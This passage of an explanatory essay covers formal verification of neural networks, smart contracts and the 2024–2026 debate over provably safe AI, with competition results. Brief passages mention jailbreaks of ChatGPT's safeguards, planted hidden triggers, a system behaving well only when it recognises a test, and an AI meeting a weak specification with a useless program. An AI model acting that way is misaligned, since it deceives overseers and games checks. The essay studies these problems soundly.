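$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta, \text{ the network does not label } x' \text{ as } t.$$

Reluplex either proves this or returns an altered image that breaks it. To find the smallest successful alteration, Carlini and colleagues started from an image produced by an existing attack and repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes. If the attack needed a change of 0.042, for example, they would check whether 0.021 was enough. A proof that it wasn't would raise the lower limit to 0.021, and a counterexample would bring down the upper limit. After about six checks, the limits would be less than 0.001 apart, which was their target.

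They applied this to adversarial training, a defence in which developers attack their own network and train it on the altered images. They tried to turn each of ten MNIST images into the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per network.

| | Ordinary network | Network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that finished, out of 90 | 38 | 81 |
| Average smallest change, in the 35 cases that finished on both | 0.039 | 0.165 |
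| Average smallest change found, all 90 cases | 0.061 | 0.203 |

In the 35 cases that finished on both networks, the defence raised the smallest successful change by a factor of 4.2. On a scale of 256 shades of grey, an attacker would have to alter pixels by about 42 shades instead of 10. Over all 90 cases the factor is 3.3, but that includes unfinished searches, in which a smaller change may exist. In 7 of the 35 cases, the defence lowered the smallest successful change, by an average of 12.8%.

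This is stronger evidence than a failed attack because, barring rounding errors in Reluplex, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also let Carlini and colleagues measure how well attacks perform. The attack they tested made changes that were on average about 12% larger than the smallest possible change, and in some cases 30% or 40% larger.

The networks were tiny, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons each. Carlini and colleagues expected a defence that is useless on large networks to be useless on small ones too, so success on a small network is some evidence for a defence, but they made clear that it does not guarantee success on larger networks.

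Robustness is easy to specify because nobody has to define what a 7 looks like. A person labels one picture, and the specification requires the network to give the same label to every picture close to that one. The same formula works for road signs or X-rays.

However, it leaves out most of what people want from a classifier. A network that labels every image as a 3 is perfectly robust. The distance measure also matches human judgement poorly. Moving a digit one pixel sideways changes some pixels by nearly the full range, yet a reader would hardly notice. A change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image plain grey, so the requirement can only apply up to some smaller distance, which nobody can calculate exactly. Carlini and colleagues called the choice of measure a difficult question and used the customary ones so that others could compare results. They also left open how to choose images that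 represent the network's behaviour in general.

### Smart contracts: software with written rules

At Meta, Dill worked on programs whose purpose could be stated in full. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers assets. The Move Prover verifies contracts written in Move, the language that Meta's engineers created for Libra, later renamed Diem. Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues described the tool in *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (2022). Engineers had written extensive specifications for all of Diem's Move code, and the prover could verify all of it in a few minutes. Every change had to pass the prover before engineers could add it to the shared code. This made proof a routine part of programming, whereas Stern and Dill had used verification on the SCI protocol only to look for bugs.

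The prover uses an SMT solver to look for counterexamples. Consider a function that pays n coins from account A to account B. A natural specification is that the payment fails if A holds fewer than n coins, and that otherwise A ends with n fewer and B with n more. A solver would find that this fails when A and B are the same account. If an account with 10 coins pays 4 to itself, it can't end with both 6 and 14. The engineer then has to decide whether to forbid such payments or specify that they change nothing.

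Dill and colleagues attributed the tool's practicality partly to the simplicity of smart contracts and of Move. The language prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data under different names, which leaves the prover far fewer possibilities to check. Engineers can also write the specification without first looking at the code, because people had rules about payments long before blockchains existed. Accounts, balances and permissions are all variables in the program, and the code consists of short functions that engineers can specify and repair one at a time.

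An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and none of its variables stands for "pedestrian" or "seven" in the way that a variable in a contract stands for a balance. Its weights aren't divided into parts with separate purposes, and retraining it to remove one fault may introduce another. The ACAS Xu networks are an intermediate case because their inputs have plain meanings but the ten requirements were not enough to keep the aircraft apart.

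The safety of even a fully specified contract depends on things outside the program. If a thief steals the secret key that controls an account and empties the account, every payment can satisfy the specification, because the program has no variable for who holds the key.

### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Affiliates Program*, an early brochure for corporate members, lists four professors as the Center's team: Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh, who works on robots that interact with people. The first three had worked together on Reluplex. The brochure gives the Center's mission as developing "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and establishing confidence in how they behave. Its list of topics starts with formal specifications for systems with AI components, then verification, and also includes safe exploration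 by learning systems, fairness and explanation. The brochure explains the need for this work by saying that people understand training algorithms quite well but find it very hard to reason about the systems those algorithms produce. Certigrad illustrates the same gap, since its theorem covers the algorithm but not the resulting model.

In *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Steve Eglash, then the institute's research director, named Dill among twelve Stanford professors working on these problems. Eglash defined a verifiable system as one "provably acting in the correct way for a range of inputs", which assumes that someone has defined what is correct. He expected safe and verifiable AI "in the near future", but *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, still found that complex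 models come with no safety guarantees on their predictions.

The Center has since grown and broadened. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists three co-directors (Barrett, Kochenderfer and Grace Gao), more than sixteen affiliated faculty and five research areas. Verification is now grouped with testing and certification in one area, and the others include large language models, human oversight and policy. Dill is now an affiliated member, and the overview credits him as a co-author of the Center's white paper. Neither the overview nor Eglash's article quotes him, so the aims of the Center he joined are not evidence of his personal opinion about advanced AI.

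In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Kochenderfer described the Center's general aim as developing "quantitative tools to assist in system validation". Validation is broader than proof because it also includes simulation and estimates of how often a system will fail, which can be used even when nobody can write a complete specification.

### Specifying the whole system

Engineers who can't specify a network's output may still be able to specify what the machine around it must do. Sadigh and two Berkeley colleagues recommended this approach in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016). They define verified AI as AI with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements, and they treat specification as one of five challenges. Nobody can formally define every picture that contains a pedestrian, but an engineer can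 require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, and then work out how accurately the network must detect them for the car to do so.

Such a requirement is a closed-loop property, like the one that Bak and Tran tested for ACAS Xu. It is much closer to what passengers care about than robustness to altered pixels. But to prove it, engineers need a model of the car, the road and the other people on it, and any mistake in that model carries over to the proof. The approach also works best where harm has a physical measure, such as distance for cars and aircraft. There is no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

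A system that keeps moving also poses a mathematical problem, because there may be no guarantee that a verifier will reach an answer. For a ReLU network, a verifier that calculates exactly will reach one if it has enough time, because the network has a finite number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Engineers often model a moving system as a hybrid automaton, which combines separate modes, such as "turning left", with quantities that change continuously, such as position. Mitra's *Reachability analysis* explains a result that Henzinger and colleagues published in 1995 about rectangular hybrid automata, in which each quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits. Even for this restricted class, the safety question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system can reach a forbidden state.

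The proof shows that these automata can imitate a simple computer with two counters, which can run any program given enough time. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The difficulty comes from the moving system and exists even without a neural network.

Undecidability means that no verifier can settle every system in the class, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. Bak and Tran's grid, for example, reduced the search to a finite number of cases. Engineers can also limit the period the requirement covers, or use a verifier that sometimes gives no answer.

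## The dispute over proof as a basis for AI safety, 2024 to 2026

Engineers need a model of a moving system's surroundings to prove something about the system. They can write one for two aircraft in an empty sky, and some researchers want to do the same for AI systems that act anywhere in the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, and that AI will soon make such proof technically feasible. They also co-wrote a fuller proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which drew detailed criticism within months.

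### What the guarantee would cover

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Outsiders can audit the certificate, which may be a yes-or-no proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computing. Chip verification has the same three parts, but the world model for an AI system must include every future effect that matters to the specification.

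Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, and a system might recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

Inferring safety from a clean test record also requires assumptions. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver. This suggests that the car fails less than once per million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing the same test. Other drivers may also become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, which would make the old record a poor guide.

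Clark Barrett, who developed Reluplex with Dill and others, is one of the proposal's seventeen authors. Dill isn't an author, but that doesn't show what he thinks of the proposal. The work he has put his name to is much narrower in scope.

| Work | What the model covers | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|
| Murphi on the SCI protocol | Up to three processors and their messages | No forbidden cache states |
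| Reluplex on ACAS Xu | One neural network at a time | Limits on a single piece of advice |
| Certigrad | A training program | Gradients that are correct on average |
| Move Prover | The code of a smart contract | Rules for payments and permissions |
| Guaranteed safe AI | An AI system and its relevant effects on the world | An acceptable level of harm |

Dill and his co-authors modelled things people had built and written down, such as a protocol or a set of weights. Guaranteed safe AI also needs models of things nobody designed, including viruses, weather and crowds.

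### Models of the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can fully represent the physical world in symbols. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

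*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be vague without being wrong. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to less than 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. A proof that covers everything in such a model also covers the real system.

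A car's brakes illustrate how this works and what it costs. At 20 metres a second, a car whose brakes slow it by *a* metres per second squared stops after

$$d = \frac{20^2}{2a} = \frac{200}{a} \text{ metres.}$$

An engineer who knows only that *a* lies between 4 and 8 can still prove that a gap of 50 metres is enough. On ice, however, *a* may drop to 1, and the car needs 200 metres. A proof based on a model that leaves out ice is valid, but the car can still crash. Adding ice to the model means the car has to keep a 200-metre gap even on a dry road. The verifier therefore has to forbid more harmless actions as the model covers more hazards.

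The co-author's further safeguard is a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. The monitor has to detect the disagreement early enough for the switch to help. If it detects ice only when the wheels slip, 50 metres from an obstacle, it can't prevent the crash.

Dickson's objection barely applies to the ACAS Xu proofs of 2017. A neural network is a mathematical object, so the verifier analyzes the actual network, apart from differences in rounding. The objection does apply to Bak and Tran's closed-loop proof, which assumed perfect sensors and that advisories are followed instantly. It also applies to reading the 2017 proofs as evidence that aircraft won't collide.

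Dickson also points to missing data about initial conditions. To predict what a new virus would do to someone, a simulation would need a detailed description of that person's body. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes.

The co-author replies that only an exact prediction needs exact starting data. This is right for the car, where the engineer never had to measure the grip of a particular road, and for ACAS Xu, where each proof covers a range of distances and speeds. It is less convincing for another of Dickson's examples, a chatbot whose answers might spread misinformation. The developer doesn't know who will read an answer or where they will post it. The developer also can't set a limit on how misleading an answer may be, because there is no agreed way to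 measure that.

The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the programme is meant to provide. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough failure rates, but takes the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero. The co-author replies that this is a false choice, because a verifier can also prove that the chance of some failure is at most 1%. Such a proof is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. Suppose two sensors each fail once in a thousand trips. A model that treats these failures as independent will predict that both sensors fail together once in a million trips. If a power cut disables both once in ten thousand trips, the true rate is about a hundred times higher.

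### Weights, world models and verified tools

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal methods but criticises the programme in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that searches for inputs that make a program break a stated property, an approach close to the bug hunting Dill recommended. He wants verification to be one part of AI safety but thinks some papers greatly overstate what it can do.

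He argues that a language model's weights are intractable because even a small model has a few billion, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. He also considers proofs irrelevant if they treat rounded numbers as exact. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, are small enough to avoid the first problem, but rounding still affects them, since Reluplex reported false counterexamples. However, "irrelevant" is too strong, because some verifiers already allow for rounding in their calculations.

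Advocates answer the point about size by checking the AI system's actions instead of its weights. In the design that the co-author describes, the system proposes an action and the verifier checks it before it takes effect. In one version, a powerful controller works alongside a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, without predicting everything the powerful controller will ever do. For example, a car can have a driver that nobody understands as long as the car can always still stop. This approach requires a safe state to return to, and a backup controller can't make someone's medical records private again after an AI agent has published them.

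Hatfield-Dodds objects that the world model's designers haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather they did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. The co-author replies that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world and that a formal model lets others inspect them. A written list of threats does that too, but a verifier also checks every combination the assumptions allow, including ones that analysts and simulations miss, as Bak and Tran found with ACAS Xu. This advantage matters much less when the assumptions are the main source of doubt.

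Both critics single out the idea of DNA synthesis machines that prove their products harmless. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader objects in a comment on Dickson's post that the advocates meant something narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

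Omohundro likewise denies claiming that formal methods can guarantee every desired safety property. He wants engineers to design infrastructure so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria", such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. Narrowing the specification answers the charge of impossibility well, but it also narrows the guarantee. A machine that blocks every sequence on a list may be well worth having, but it will still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

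Another proposal is to have AI write verified software and use it in place of general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing such software but not relying on it as a replacement. He doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that anyone can turn a planning tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that out. Tegmark conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, they will be able to express more of what they have learned as provably safe code. If he is right, Hatfield-Dodds's first objection weakens, but the second remains because a proof that a planner works correctly doesn't limit what people use it to plan.

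### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Since 2020, developers of neural-network verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had originally taken days to settle. Three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN often needed only two seconds.

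The best tools calculate bounds on what the network can output. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. Each ReLU can reach 1, so simply adding the two maximum values gives y ≤ 2, which proves nothing. A tighter method uses the fact that, for z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

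$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1,$$

and the requirement holds. The tools push such lines through the network layer by layer, using graphics processors to handle many cases at once. If the final bound is too loose, they split a ReLU or a range of inputs into cases and try again.

| Networks | Parameters | Requirement | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on a single piece of advice | 186 of 186 |
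| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |

Other problems involved checking whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether a larger input always gives a larger output. The transformers are tiny compared with VGG16, but they multiply internal values by one another, which makes good bounds harder to find, so the number of parameters is not the only difficulty. Language models are also transformers, and one with 3 billion parameters is about 40,000 times larger than the bigger of these two.

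A model that recognises 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) can receive about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) recommends proofs about structured sets of texts, such as all those that match a formal pattern. Verifiers that analyse a network's internals can cover many inputs at once. On large networks, however, they usually rely on incomplete methods, which may not reach a verdict, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

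The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid the problem. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. Even for this small network, 662 of the 1,080 requirements turned out to be false.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but four tools solved all 100 of the 3-SAT puzzles that the organisers encoded as ReLU networks. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young lists the NP-completeness of some forms of self-verification among the fundamental limits on AI safety. The ACAS Xu results suggest that NP-completeness alone is a weak reason to be pessimistic about a particular system.

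In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026; Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026). This removes a standard reason for thinking that verifying networks must take exponential time in the worst case, but it doesn't provide a polynomial-time method. Whether one exists depends on whether P equals NP, which is still unknown.

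The competition also shows how hard it is to check the verification tools themselves. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner's single failure came on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) mentions a fault in Marabou, a verifier from Barrett, Katz and Haoze Wu. On transformers, Marabou could report that no counterexample existed when there should have been one.

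A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox works by sampling, and its developer calls its claims of proof "high-confidence but unsound", yet it earned points for 115 of them on ACAS Xu. ACT, which finished tenth, received full marks for claimed proofs of all 200 transformer requirements. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply checkable proofs.

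### Proofs written by AI

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was a sign that the effort this work requires is falling quickly. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and no wrong answers were found in the main track. Nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, and Vibecheck can't verify the agent that wrote it, which is far too large.

AI can now also write very large proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the proof assistant behind Certigrad. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified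 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), also reports a computer check that confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. Like a voter-verified paper record, such a proof lets people accept a result without trusting the machine that produced it.

People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis. That is comparatively easy, because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on it for more than a century. Software developers usually have to work out the statement themselves. Suppose one wants a program that sorts a list and writes this specification:

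$$\text{for all } i < j:\quad \mathrm{output}_i \le \mathrm{output}_j$$

If a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Otherwise an AI system can deliver the useless program with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

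In what Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person writes the formal specification and AI produces the verified software. AI can also draft the specification from a plain English description, but the developer then has to decide whether the draft matches what they intended. When proofs take little effort, the developer can ask for the strangest program that satisfies the draft, see that it returns the empty list, and correct the mistake within minutes. Stern and Dill had repaired their SCI specification in much the same way. AI therefore makes proof much easier and specification somewhat easier, mostly where people can recognise a bad example.

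No prover can show that a system meets a requirement it violates. The 662 failures among the sentence classifiers were counterexamples, so a more powerful AI could not have proved the requirement in those cases. Current chatbots probably also violate the requirement that they never give dangerous advice, since users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Developers would have to change the system, by retraining it or by putting a checked barrier between it and the world, before anyone could prove that it met the requirement.

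Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would not greatly improve formal models of the world until it was too late to matter. Omohundro expected that AI would soon produce systems with verified proofs quickly and cheaply. Events have favoured Omohundro on the cost of proofs but have done little to settle the argument about world models, because mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis can be stated without measuring anything. An AI system could propose a model of how tyres grip ice and use it to prove that a given distance is safe, but engineers would still have to test the model on real roads.
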